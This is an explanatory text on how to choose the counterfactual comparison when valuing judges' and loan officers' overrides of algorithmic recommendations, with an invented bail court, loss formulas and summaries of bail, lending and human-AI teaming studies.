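# Choosing the counterfactual comparison when valuing human overrides of algorithms

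## Recommendations, overrides and outcomes that go unrecorded

In many courts, banks and hospitals, an algorithm recommends a decision and a person chooses whether to follow it. As Angelova, Dobbie and Yang explain in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), the hope is that people will use information the algorithm lacks to correct bad predictions, but they may also bring back the biases and mistakes that made an algorithm attractive.

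Finding out which of these happens requires a comparison, because the value of overruling an algorithm depends on what would have happened otherwise. The algorithm might have decided alone, the person might have decided without seeing the algorithm's output, or some other rule might have applied to both. Statisticians call each of these alternatives a counterfactual, and different counterfactuals can give different answers for the same cases. The example here is bail decisions in the United States, which much of the research also uses.

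### One bail hearing

Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or stay in jail unless they can pay bail. Bail is meant to bring defendants back to court and to protect the community from further crime, so the judge is in effect predicting what the defendant will do over the coming months. Kentucky has used algorithms to help judges with this decision since 1976. The version in force from March 2011 to July 2013, which McKay reproduces in *Who decides?* (2025), is simple enough to work by hand. It has twelve yes-or-no questions, each worth between one and seven points, with a maximum total of 24.

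A hypothetical defendant moved to the county six months ago (2 points), has no verified means of support (1), has earlier misdemeanor convictions (2) and picked up the new charge while another case was pending (7). The total of 12 falls in the moderate-risk band, which runs from 6 to 13, and a law of June 2011 recommended no money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. The judge, who sees the risk band but not the exact score, therefore has a recommendation to release. But the judge finds the arresting officer's account alarming and sets bail at a sum the defendant cannot raise, so the defendant goes to jail. In a real Kentucky case from 2018 that McKay recounts, a man who could not pay $7,500 spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

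A prediction differs from a recommendation, although a judge often receives them together. The 12 points are the prediction. The recommendation comes from applying a cut-off, here 13, which the legislature could have set at 9 or 17 without changing anybody's score. For this reason, Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* treats the two as separate influences on a judge. Kentucky's law made no recommendation for people above the cut-off. Elsewhere, as in the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied, the tool recommends release at or below the cut-off and detention above it, which is simpler to reason about.

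After the hearing, the court's file contains the score, the recommendation and the judge's decision. It does not show whether the defendant would have returned to court if released, and there is no record of what the same judge would have decided from the same papers without the recommendation.

### Four symbols

A little notation keeps these items apart. For recommendations and decisions, 1 means detain and 0 means release.

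| Symbol | Meaning | In the hearing above | Known afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | the algorithm's recommendation | 0 (release) | yes |
| D(1) | the human decision with the recommendation shown | 1 (detain) | yes |
| D(0) | the human decision without it | ? | no |
| Y(0) | misconduct if released (1 = yes, 0 = no) | ? | no |

In D(1) and D(0), the number in brackets shows whether the judge saw the recommendation, but in Y(0) it stands for the decision to release. Misconduct means failing to appear in court or committing a new crime before trial.

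Y(0) is a *potential outcome*, meaning what would happen in a case under a given decision, whether or not anyone made that decision. The defendant in jail has a Y(0) just as a released one does. The jailed defendant's Y(0) is what that person would have done if released, and nobody will observe it.

The notation follows *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), a statistical paper built around a bail experiment in Wisconsin. The paper uses 1 for cash bail, which some people pay and so go free, but here 1 means outright detention. (Angelova and her co-authors use 1 for release.) The notation makes two simplifications. First, it assumes that release has the same effect on a defendant whoever ordered it and however they reached the decision. A judge who changed defendants' behaviour by telling them their scores would break that assumption. Second,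 it counts only behaviour after release. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the right decision might depend on both potential outcomes, since bail does little good if the person who pays it would offend anyway. This matters less with outright detention, because a detained person cannot skip a court date.

An *override* is a final human decision that differs from the recommendation, so D(1) ≠ A. Angelova and colleagues name two kinds. The judge made a *harsh override* by jailing the Kentucky defendant when the algorithm would have released him. If the defendant had scored 18 and the judge had released him against a recommendation to detain, that would have been a *lenient override*.

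### Selective labels

After a lenient override, the defendant is released, and within a few months the court learns whether he came back, so Y(0) is recorded. If a harsh override sends him to jail instead, Y(0) is not recorded.

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this situation in *The Selective Labels Problem*. In machine learning, labels are the recorded outcomes used to check predictions. They are *selective* when they exist only for cases that received one of the possible decisions, as in bail, where only release produces a label.

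The problem also arises outside the courts. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls encountering it as a graduate student, while consulting for a company that made very small loans. When a loan officer had approved an application that the algorithm would have refused, the repayment records showed who was right. But when the officer had refused an application that the algorithm would have approved, there was no loan and so no repayment record. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes such missing outcomes as pervasive, especially when a decision screens people in or out.

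Jailed defendants may differ in risk from released defendants with the same score, because judges do not choose whom to jail at random. If 20 percent of released defendants with 12 points missed court or reoffended, a researcher cannot assume that 20 percent of the jailed ones with 12 points would have done so. Imai, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025), in the slides of a talk that shares its title with the Wisconsin paper, give examples of what a judge may know and the score omits: a police officer's affidavit about the arrest, or a defence lawyer's remarks about the defendant's family and job. If judges use such information well, the people they jail are riskier than the people they release at the same score, but the difference could disappear or reverse if they use it badly. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats this hidden information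 as compounding the problem of missing outcomes. The hidden information is the harder part of the problem, because a researcher who had every document the judge saw could at least compare jailed and released defendants whose cases looked similar to the judge.

The missing outcomes may also influence judges' decisions. McKay points out that a judge's mistakes become visible only after a lenient decision, when a released defendant fails to appear or commits a crime. A needless detention looks the same as a wise one. This imbalance may push judges to detain more defendants, which would leave more outcomes unrecorded.

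D(0), the other question mark in the table, is missing for a different reason. A human decision can be observed only under the conditions in which the person made it, so once a judge has seen the recommendation, no one can observe how that judge would have decided the same case without it. As D'Amour notes, one can run the algorithm on old cases at any time to see what it would have recommended, even in cases where no judge saw its output. A is therefore available for every case with the necessary inputs on file.

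### Policies and their errors

A *policy* is a rule or arrangement that yields a decision for every case. "Release everyone with 13 points or fewer and detain the rest" is a policy. So is "the judge sees the recommendation and then decides", even though nobody can write down the judge's decisions in advance.

Any policy can go wrong in two ways. It can release someone who then misbehaves, or detain someone who would have behaved. To add the two together one needs an exchange rate, and that is the *loss ratio*: the cost of a needless detention relative to a release that ends in misconduct. Writing it as ℓ, the total loss of a policy is

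loss = (releases that end in misconduct) + ℓ × (needless detentions).

Suppose a policy produces three releases that end in misconduct and five needless detentions. With ℓ = 1, its loss is 8, the number of errors. With ℓ = 2, its loss is 13, and a policy that jails fewer people compares more favorably. Data can't determine the right value of ℓ, because it expresses how bad one thinks it is to jail a person needlessly. A ratio of 1 is a convenient starting point and makes the arithmetic easy to follow, but it is also a moral position.

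### Why an override rate says little

Courts and researchers can count overrides without knowing any value of Y(0), which is probably why they so often do. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?* reports that, where the tool recommends release, 15 percent of judges follow it less than 40 percent of the time and 22 percent follow it more than 70 percent of the time. Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City’s Pretrial Release Assessment* reports that judges in the Bronx and Brooklyn followed recommendations to release most often and judges on Staten Island least often. These rates don't show whether the Staten Island judges are preventing crimes or jailing people unnecessarily.

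Two judges might each overrule ten recommendations to release. All ten people jailed by the first judge would have fled or reoffended if released, but none of the second judge's ten would have. The first judge's overrides prevent ten failures, while the second's cause ten needless detentions. Their override rates and files are still the same, because Y(0), the outcome if released, is missing for all twenty people.

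An override rate also combines different reasons for overriding. Angelova and colleagues separate a judge who wants a different share of defendants released from a judge who disagrees about which defendants are risky. A strict judge in Kentucky might accept the algorithm's ranking and still jail everyone above 9 points. Each decision to jail a defendant with 10 to 13 points would then count as a harsh override. The rate depends on the cut-off too. If the cut-off were lowered from 13 to 11, and the algorithm recommended detention above it, the same decision to jail a defendant with 12 points would count as following the algorithm.

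Override rates also cannot capture some effects of recommendations. Suppose the algorithm recommends detention, and the judge detains a defendant whom they would have released without the recommendation. In symbols, A = 1, D(0) = 0 and D(1) = 1. The recommendation changed the decision, but the case counts as agreement.

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) includes rejection and correction rates among the things to verify. It also warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean desirable oversight, and recommends qualitative case reviews alongside the rates. Case reviews are an improvement, but reviewers still need to say what they are comparing the cases with.

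For example, a court administrator might list every lenient override that "turned out well", meaning that the defendant came back to court and stayed out of trouble. This list omits the lenient overrides that ended badly. The same standard can't be used to evaluate harsh overrides, because if success means the absence of misconduct, every jailed defendant is a success. Even after fixing both problems, the administrator would still have to work out how much a single override was worth, such as one for a defendant with A = 1, D(1) = 0 and Y(0) = 0.

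If the alternative is the algorithm deciding alone, the defendant would have gone to jail needlessly, and the override saved one unit of loss. If the alternative is the same judge working without the algorithm, the value depends on D(0), the decision the judge would then have made. If the judge would have released the defendant anyway, the arrangement saved nothing in this case. If the alternative is the same algorithm with a more lenient cut-off that would also have released this defendant, the override again saved nothing. Because the outcome is the same in all three comparisons, a list of good outcomes can't be valued until someone specifies the alternative.

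### The two choices

Before estimating anything, a researcher has to choose an *estimand*, the exact quantity the study will estimate. One example is the difference in total loss, over last year's hearings, between judges who could overrule the recommendation and a rule that made it binding. "The value of human oversight" is too vague to be an estimand, and making it this specific takes two choices.

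One choice is which policy to compare with. McKay, drawing on Albright, lays out four arrangements: judges receive no algorithmic information, judges receive a prediction, judges receive a prediction with a recommendation, or a rule dictates the outcome. Any of these could serve as the alternative to any other, and each rule-based version has a variant for every possible cut-off. Ben-Michael and colleagues compare people alone, people with the algorithm and the algorithm alone. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, and note that other measures are possible. The alternatives also differ in which missing values someone must fill in. In an invented court, such as the one with 1,000 defendants in the next section, every missing value can be given a number.

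The other choice is whether to value the standing power to override or a stated set of overrides. Valuing a set means asking what difference the changed decisions made in those cases, for example in all of last year's harsh overrides. Valuing the power means asking how the whole system would have performed without it, counting the time and other resources it uses. A judge might spend a month reading every file carefully and end up following every recommendation. The set of overrides is then empty, so its value is zero. The power to override still took a month of the judge's time, and whether it brought any benefit depends on what the court would have done without it.

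## Three ways to decide and the three differences between them

A court could end overriding by making every recommendation binding or by no longer showing recommendations to judges. Together with the usual arrangement, these options give three policies to compare. Under the *algorithm-alone policy*, the recommendation takes effect in every case. Under the *human-alone policy*, judges decide every case without seeing the algorithm's output. Under the *human-with-algorithm policy*, judges see the recommendation and make the final decision.

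The loss formula applies to all three. Write D\* for whatever decision a policy produces. The policy's expected loss, meaning its average loss per case, is

R(D\*) = Pr(Y(0) = 1 and D\* = 0) + ℓ × Pr(Y(0) = 0 and D\* = 1).

The terms are the same two kinds of error as before, now counted as shares of all defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues call this expected loss the classification risk. D\* is D(0) for the human-alone policy, A for the algorithm-alone policy, and D(1) for the human-with-algorithm policy. Y(0) is the same in all three.

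### An invented court

The court in this example and all its numbers are invented. It handles 1,000 defendants a year. The algorithm recommends release for 700 of them and detention for 300, and the judges see each recommendation before deciding. The table gives Y(0) for every defendant, including those in jail.

| Recommendation (A) | Decision with it shown, D(1) | People | Misconduct if released | No misconduct if released |
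|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 600 | 60 | 540 |
| Release | Detain (harsh override) | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Detain | Release (lenient override) | 150 | 45 | 105 |
| Detain | Detain | 150 | 90 | 60 |
| All | | 1,000 | 225 | 775 |

The algorithm-alone policy would release all 700 people in the first two rows, of whom 60 + 30 = 90 would commit misconduct. It would jail the 300 people in the next two rows, 105 + 60 = 165 of them needlessly. With ℓ = 1, the total loss is 90 + 165 = 255.

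The judges who see the recommendation instead release the 750 people in the first and third rows, of whom 60 + 45 = 105 commit misconduct. They jail the other 250, of whom 70 + 60 = 130 would have behaved. Their total is 105 + 130 = 235.

The human-alone policy needs a second table, because a judge may decide the same case differently without the recommendation. Suppose the same judges had heard the same 1,000 people without an algorithm.

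| Recommendation (A), not shown | Decision without it, D(0) | People | Misconduct if released | No misconduct if released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 620 | 66 | 554 |
| Release | Detain | 80 | 24 | 56 |
| Detain | Release | 130 | 52 | 78 |
| Detain | Detain | 170 | 83 | 87 |
| All | | 1,000 | 225 | 775 |

They would have released 66 + 52 = 118 people who then committed misconduct, and needlessly jailed 56 + 87 = 143, for a total of 261 mistakes.

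| Policy | People released | Releases ending in misconduct | Needless detentions | Total loss (ℓ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 700 | 90 | 165 | 255 |
| Human alone | 750 | 118 | 143 | 261 |
| Human with algorithm | 750 | 105 | 130 | 235 |

Dividing by 1,000 gives the expected losses: 0.255, 0.261 and 0.235.

The judges release 750 people with or without the recommendation, so any gain from seeing it comes from releasing different people. The algorithm releases 50 fewer, so some of the gap between its results and the judges' may come from where its cut-off is set.

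The judges also depart from the recommendation more often when they can see it (250 cases) than when they cannot (80 + 130 = 210), which is a little unusual. In the Wisconsin bail experiment, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that judges' decisions differed from the recommendation in 30 percent of cases when they could not see it and in about 25 percent when they could. The invented pattern is still possible, because a judge who knows what the score already covers may be more willing to act on what it leaves out.

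### The differences

Subtracting one policy's loss from another's gives three differences.

| Difference | Question it answers | In the invented court |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone minus human with algorithm | Should people see the algorithm's output? | 261 − 235 = 26 |
| Algorithm alone minus human with algorithm | Should people keep the final say? | 255 − 235 = 20 |
| Human alone minus algorithm alone | Who decides better unaided? | 261 − 255 = 6 |

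A court needs only the top row if the law reserves bail decisions for a judge, because it can choose whether to buy the tool but can't let the tool decide. A lender that already has an automated system and is deciding whether to let staff overrule it needs the middle row. Someone choosing between two separate systems, one staffed and one automatic, needs the bottom row.

Any two of these differences fix the third. In symbols,

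R(D(0)) − R(D(1)) = [R(D(0)) − R(A)] + [R(A) − R(D(1))],

because R(A) enters once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign and cancels. In the invented court, 26 = 6 + 20. This is only arithmetic, but it holds only if all the terms refer to the same cases, the same loss ratio and the same three policies. Nobody can take the gain from showing judges a tool in one county, subtract the gap between judges and a different tool in another, and call the remainder the value of the final say.

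The bottom row is also a poor guide to the middle one. In the invented court, unaided judges do slightly worse than the algorithm. An administrator who knew only that might stop judges from overruling it, which would add 20 errors. A judge who predicts worse than the algorithm on average can still improve on its decisions if they overrule it in the right cases.

The three differences are not equally easy to measure. The Wisconsin experiment randomly varied whether the judge saw the recommendation, which is enough to estimate the top row, even though nobody learns what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Suppose the invented court had done the same with two large groups, and the numbers above described each group. Without the recommendation, the court sees 750 releases, of which 118 end in misconduct and 632 do not. With it, 105 end in misconduct and 645 do not, so 13 fewer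 releases end in misconduct. The court cannot observe needless detentions in either group, but both groups contain the same number of people who would behave if released (775). Since 13 more of them are free with the recommendation, 13 fewer are in jail. The difference in loss is therefore 13 + 13 = 26, which the court can calculate without knowing that the totals are 261 and 235.

Ben-Michael and colleagues prove this in general and apply it to interim data on 1,891 first-arrest cases. Showing the judge the recommendation did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, and the overall error rate stayed the same. The other two rows are harder to estimate because the algorithm's decision did not take effect by itself in any group. For these, the experiment gives a range of possible values rather than a single estimate.

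### Beating the human, and beating the better of the two

Laboratory experiments avoid much of this trouble. If the task is to name the bird in a photograph, the researcher knows the right answer for every picture and can score people, the AI system and the two together.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 such experiments from 74 papers that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only papers that reported all three performances. In more than 95 percent of the systems, people made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the combination is mostly what this text calls human with algorithm.

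They distinguish *human augmentation*, where the combination does better than the human alone, from *synergy*, where it does better than both the human alone and the AI alone. The invented court meets both standards, because the judges with the recommendation made 235 errors, compared with 261 for the unaided judges and 255 for the algorithm. With 258 errors, they would still have improved on the unaided judges by 3 but done worse than the algorithm by 3. It would then be true both that the tool had helped the judges and that the judges' overrides had made its decisions worse.

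Which standard to apply depends on which options are available. Vaccaro and colleagues accept augmentation as the useful measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. They argue that in other cases, most people who praise human-AI teams are assuming synergy, since otherwise one would use either the human or the AI alone, whichever performs better.

The experiments measured performance in different units, so the meta-analysis converts each result into an effect size, Hedges' g. Hedges' g is the difference between two average performances divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Across 370 effect sizes, human-algorithm combinations did better on average than humans alone (g = 0.64, 95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). They did worse on average than the better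 of the human alone and the algorithm alone (g = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07).

The supplement also compares the combinations with the AI alone. They scored 0.30 higher on average, although the interval runs from −0.03 to 0.62 and so includes zero. The combinations did better than humans on average and probably better than AI on average, yet worse than the better of the two, because which one is better changes from one experiment to the next. In the 249 effect sizes where the AI was stronger alone, the combination scored 0.54 lower than the AI, or about half a standard deviation. In the 121 where the human was stronger, the combination scored 0.46 higher than the human and 2.20 higher than the AI, which performed poorly in those cases. The 0.30 average mixes these two groups, so it doesn't describe the result in either.

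Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong that shows both patterns with the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy.

| Percent correct | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 |
| Classifying birds | 81 | 73 | 90 |

With hotel reviews, seeing the AI's answer raised people's accuracy by 14 points, but giving them the final say lowered accuracy by 4 points compared with the AI alone. The AI's lead over unaided people was 18 points, so the sum again works (14 = 18 − 4). With birds, seeing the AI's answer raised people's accuracy by 9 points, and giving them the final say raised accuracy by 17 points compared with the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust themselves. That is plausible, but comparing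 the experiments can't confirm it.

Results also vary widely around the averages. In decision tasks scored by accuracy, which are the closest to a bail hearing, the human and AI together beat the AI alone in 165 of 315 comparisons, and beat whichever of them did better alone in 140. These proportions are too close to half to predict the result in a particular court.

The AI systems in those experiments are now old. In October 2026 the same researchers published a successor, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers only generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators. AI agents update it as new studies appear by searching for papers, reading them and extracting the numbers. It reports 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set. As before, combinations of humans and AI did better than humans alone (g = 0.53, 0.45 to 0.61)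 but worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18).

The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, because most papers in the newer analysis never tested the AI by itself. The great majority of this research therefore bears on whether people should see the AI's output, but not on whether they should keep the final say. The experiments that did test all three may be unrepresentative, as Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge. Removing eight outliers from the 54 experiments shrinks the shortfall to −0.20. The gain over humans alone is also open to doubt, because in both meta-analyses smaller experiments tended to report larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

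Another objection is that the experiments gave people little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers from the first meta-analysis. The typical study had one session, about 30 trials and no practice. Only 10 of the 74 told people the correct answer after each case. In those 10, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), and in the rest they did worse (−0.17). Neither figure differs clearly from zero, and no study randomly varied whether people got feedback, so the evidence is correlational, as Berger and colleagues say.

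If they are right, the laboratory average understates what experienced people can do with an algorithm. It's less obvious that judges would benefit, because despite their years of practice, they get no feedback on the people they jail (the selective labels problem).

### Machines against loan officers

Some of the best evidence from outside the laboratory on whether people or algorithms decide better unaided comes from car loans. In 2013, one of the ten largest car lenders in the United States introduced an automated system for underwriting, which means deciding whether to lend and on what terms. For a time, the lender randomly assigned each application to either the system or a human underwriter, with equal probability. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) uses this random assignment to compare them. About 2 million applications from some 4,000 dealerships led to roughly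 140,000 loans.

In relative terms, the machine's loans earned 10.2 percent more profit and had a 6.8 percent lower default rate. Jansen and colleagues reported in 2021 that, in absolute terms, profit rose by 2.7 percentage points from a base of 26.4 percent and defaults fell by 1.6 points. The machine also charged 0.44 percentage points more interest. The two performed about equally on simple, low-risk loans, and the machine's lead came mainly from risky and complicated ones.

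Random assignment makes this a strong test because neither side could pick the easier applicants. But the headline figures cover only loans that the lender made, so they leave out creditworthy applicants whom the machine or the underwriter wrongly refused. Measuring profit per application instead of per loan would account for the business lost through those refusals, just as the loss formula counts needless detentions.

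Even if the machine did better, the experiment cannot settle whether the lender should let underwriters overrule it. Some applications went to people working without the machine's decision, and others went to a machine that nobody could overrule. No underwriter saw the machine's decision and chose whether to change it. In the notation above, the experiment compares R(D(0)) with R(A) but does not measure R(D(1)).

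Suppose the administrator of the invented court knows only that unaided judges make 261 errors and the algorithm makes 255. Judges who saw the recommendation might make 235 errors, in which case giving them the final say prevents 20. They might instead make 258, which adds 3 errors, or 290, which adds 35. The algorithm's lead of 6 over unaided judges is compatible with all three outcomes.

Running the machine's equation on the applications that people handled would not solve this problem. It would find cases where the underwriter disagreed with the machine without seeing its decision (D(0) ≠ A), whereas an override is a disagreement after seeing it (D(1) ≠ A). Seeing the machine's decision might have led the underwriter to accept it, or to check the file again and find a better reason to object.

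The underwriters might also have behaved differently as reviewers. Jansen and colleagues explain that the underwriters worked from guidelines that sorted borrowers into risk tiers, each with its own interest rate, while the machine put the same risk factors into an equation. The lender restricted loans above 125 percent of the car's value and required a higher interest rate on them. Human underwriters made a suspicious number of loans just below that line, where the machine's default rate after 36 months was 8 percentage points lower than theirs. In slides discussing the experiment, the economist Sasha Indarte (2021) notes that underwriters earned an average of about $41 per contract, plus quarterly pay tied to how their loans performed. Part of the machine's lead may therefore reflect how the lender paid its underwriters, and a reviewer on a fixed salary who saw only the machine's doubtful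 cases would be doing a different job.

Indarte lists "What degree of managerial override is desirable?" among the questions for future work. To answer it, the lender would have needed a third group of applications, in which underwriters saw the machine's decision and could change it. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) came closer to this in *Machine + Man*. They studied lenders who relied on another company's machine-generated credit scores, and gave a random half of them a slider for adjusting the score, so the two halves differed in how much discretion they had. According to Jansen and colleagues, Costello's team found that this discretion improved somewhat on the machine's recommendations.

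## What "algorithm alone" means: cut-offs, capacity and release rates

In the invented court, the algorithm alone makes 255 errors under a policy that releases 700 people, but the same scores could support many other policies. Besides choosing a cut-off, someone has to decide how to handle missing scores and unusual cases, and make sure the jail has room for everyone the rule would detain.

### From a score to a policy

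Researchers can leave out the cases an algorithm can't handle, but a court has to decide them. In their bail study, Angelova and colleagues dropped 646 cases that lacked a risk score or other important information. They dropped another 2,144 in which a detainer, a separate hold on the defendant, ruled out release whatever the algorithm recommended. A court relying on the algorithm alone would still need a rule for the 646. It could release these defendants, jail them until someone completes their files, or send them to a judge, but then a judge would be making some of the decisions.

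Unusual cases raise a similar problem. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) finds that short decision trees can reproduce judges' bail decisions fairly accurately, but it still makes a case for human overrides when the data contain errors or a defendant's circumstances are unusual. To handle such cases, the city that Angelova and colleagues studied let pretrial services officers recommend departing from the algorithm, with a supervisor's approval. Officers did so in about 8 percent of all cases, nearly always to recommend detention. Anyone proposing to let the algorithm decide there would have to say whether the officers kept this role.

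Limited jail capacity can also prevent a court from following all of the algorithm's recommendations. Suppose the invented court's jail has 250 places and the algorithm recommends detaining 300 people. Somebody has to choose 50 of them to release. If the court releases the 50 with the lowest scores, it has in effect moved the cut-off. If it releases the 50 who have been detained longest, it is following another policy, with a different number of errors.

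### Three versions in the invented court

"The algorithm alone" can mean at least three things: the algorithm's recommendations as issued, its ranking with the cut-off moved to match the judges' release rate, or its ranking with a new cut-off chosen to minimize a stated loss.

The *same-rate comparison* moves the algorithm's cut-off until it releases as many people as the judges do. To match the judges' 750 releases, the algorithm must also release the 50 lowest-scoring people among the 300 it would detain. If 10 of these 50 would commit misconduct and 40 would not, releases ending in misconduct rise from 90 to 100, needless detentions fall from 165 to 125, and their total falls from 255 to 225.

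Choosing a cut-off afresh takes a little algebra. If a defendant has probability p of misconduct, releasing that person costs p on average and detaining them costs ℓ × (1 − p). Release is cheaper when

p < ℓ / (1 + ℓ).

With ℓ = 1, the court should release anyone whose risk is below one half. That includes the 50 people just discussed, whose risk is 20 percent. Suppose that the next 60 people by score have a risk of 40 percent, so 24 of them would commit misconduct, and that everyone with a higher score has a risk above one half. The best cut-off then releases 810 people.

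| Policy | Released | Releases ending in misconduct | As a share of releases | Needless detentions | Total loss (ℓ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human with algorithm | 750 | 105 | 14.0% | 130 | 235 |
| Algorithm as issued | 700 | 90 | 12.9% | 165 | 255 |
| Algorithm at the judges' release rate | 750 | 100 | 13.3% | 125 | 225 |
| Algorithm with the cut-off chosen afresh | 810 | 124 | 15.3% | 89 | 213 |

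The judges make 20 fewer errors than the algorithm as issued, but 10 more than the same algorithm with a different cut-off. The judges, defendants and scores are the same in both comparisons.

The fourth column shows why misconduct rates can mislead when policies release different numbers of people. The last policy has the highest misconduct rate but the lowest total loss, because it releases more medium-risk people, most of whom commit no misconduct. Ranking the four policies by misconduct rate alone would almost reverse their ranking by total loss.

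The freshly chosen cut-off is the hardest of the three to work out because it depends on ℓ and requires a good estimate of risk for people with high scores. Judges release these people less often, so the court knows less about them. With ℓ = 1/4, the threshold is a risk of one fifth, and the court would gain nothing by moving the cut-off past the first 50 people.

### Leniency and skill

The judges' lead of 20 over the algorithm as issued has two parts:

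255 − 235 = (255 − 225) + (225 − 235) = 30 − 10.

If the court releases 50 more people and picks them by score, it makes 30 fewer errors. The judges also release 750 people, but not the same 750, and their choice leads to 10 more errors than the algorithm's. The net reduction of 20 errors comes from the judges' leniency, and it would be larger if they told cases apart as well as the algorithm does.

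A judge who accepted the algorithm's ranking but thought the court jailed too many people would release 50 people the algorithm recommended jailing, and would make 225 errors in total. These overrides avoid 30 errors compared with the algorithm as issued, but none compared with the algorithm at the same release rate, so the court could have had the same benefit by changing the algorithm's cut-off.

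Whether the judge still deserves full credit for that benefit depends on whether the court can change the cut-off. If a statute or a vendor's contract fixes it, overriding may be the only way to release those 50 people, and the as-issued comparison is the right one for deciding whether to keep overrides. If the court can readily change the cut-off, the same-rate comparison better shows what it would lose by ending overrides.

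The two comparisons also differ in how much they depend on ℓ. The judges' loss is 105 + 130ℓ and the loss of the algorithm as issued is 90 + 165ℓ, so the judges do better only if ℓ is above 3/7, or about 0.43. Someone who thinks a release that ends in misconduct is three times as bad as a needless detention would prefer the algorithm. At equal release rates, both policies jail 250 people, so they differ by the same number in each kind of error, just as the judges did with and without the recommendation. The algorithm makes five fewer errors of each kind, so its loss is lower at any positive ℓ. The best argument for the same-rate comparison is that people who disagree about how harsh a court should be can still agree on which policy sorts defendants better.

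### Earlier same-rate comparisons

*The Selective Labels Problem* proposed an early method of this kind, called contraction. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and a stricter colleague with a similar mix of cases releases 80. The researcher starts with the lenient judge's 90 releases, whose outcomes are all recorded, and counts the 10 with the highest risk scores as jailed by the algorithm. The researcher can then compare the remaining 80 with the 80 the stricter judge released, without guessing how any jailed defendant would have behaved.

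But the lenient judge had already jailed 10 people, so the remaining 80 reflect that judge's choices as well as the algorithm's. The method also works only for making a lenient judge's caseload stricter, because it can't show how the people that judge jailed would have behaved if released.

Several of the same researchers later compared judges with a machine-learning model in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018). According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, their model could have cut crime by up to 24.7 percent with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime. The two figures come from the same model at different cut-offs. Angelova and colleagues treat that work as evidence about judges working alone, and they themselves study how judges perform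 when able to see and overrule an algorithm's recommendation.

### Sixty-two judges and 37,855 cases

Their data cover October 2016 to March 2020. The 62 judges usually decided before the hearing, based on a written report that showed the scores, the recommendation and some facts the algorithm did not use, such as whether the defendant was homeless. The hearing was a video call that generally lasted less than five minutes.

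| Recommendation | Judge's decision | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 28,208 |
| Release | Detain (harsh override) | 3,784 |
| Detain | Release (lenient override) | 3,142 |
| Detain | Detain | 2,721 |
| All | | 37,855 |

The judges overrode 18 percent of all recommendations. They overrode 54 percent of recommendations to detain but only 12 percent of recommendations to release, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a short summary of the study.

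For each judge j, the researchers find the cut-off s(j) at which the algorithm would release the same share of defendants as the judge does. They then calculate

ΔM = M_j − M_s(j),

where M_j is the share of the judge's released defendants who commit misconduct and M_s(j) is the same share for the algorithm at that cut-off. A positive ΔM means that the judge's decisions let through more misconduct than the algorithm's would have. In the invented court it is 14.0 − 13.3, or about 0.7 percentage points. For the whole city, the researchers average ΔM over the judges, weighted by their caseloads.

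Unlike M_j, M_s(j) can't be observed directly, because the algorithm would release some people whom the judges jailed, and the data don't show how they would have behaved. One response is to calculate bounds from the two extreme assumptions. If every jailed defendant would have behaved, 98 percent of the judges do worse than the algorithm, and if every one would have committed misconduct, none do. That range is too wide to help anyone choose a policy, though bounds that use more information can be narrower.

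Angelova and colleagues use differences between judges to narrow the uncertainty left by missing outcomes. Which judge a defendant gets depends on who is working that shift, so within a given shift and period each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. The researchers take only the defendants whom the algorithm would release. For each judge, they plot the misconduct rate among those the judge released against the share of this group the judge released. A judge who had released all of them would have no missing outcomes, and that judge's misconduct rate would be the rate for the whole group. So the researchers draw a straight line through the 62 points and read off its height at 100 percent. This gives an estimated misconduct rate of 13.8 percent if the algorithm's recommendations had taken effect automatically. They repeat this at other cut-offs and join the results, which gives the algorithm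 an estimated misconduct rate for every release rate the judges used.

At equal release rates, the judges' misconduct rate was on average 2.4 percentage points (standard error 0.5), or about 15 percent, higher than the algorithm's. An estimated 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 percent did better. These figures come from the 2023 working paper, and the 90 and 10 percent estimates also appear in the published abstract by Angelova and colleagues in the *Review of Economic Studies* (2025). The Wisconsin experiment found no significant effect, but this doesn't contradict these figures because it tested whether judges improve when they see a recommendation.

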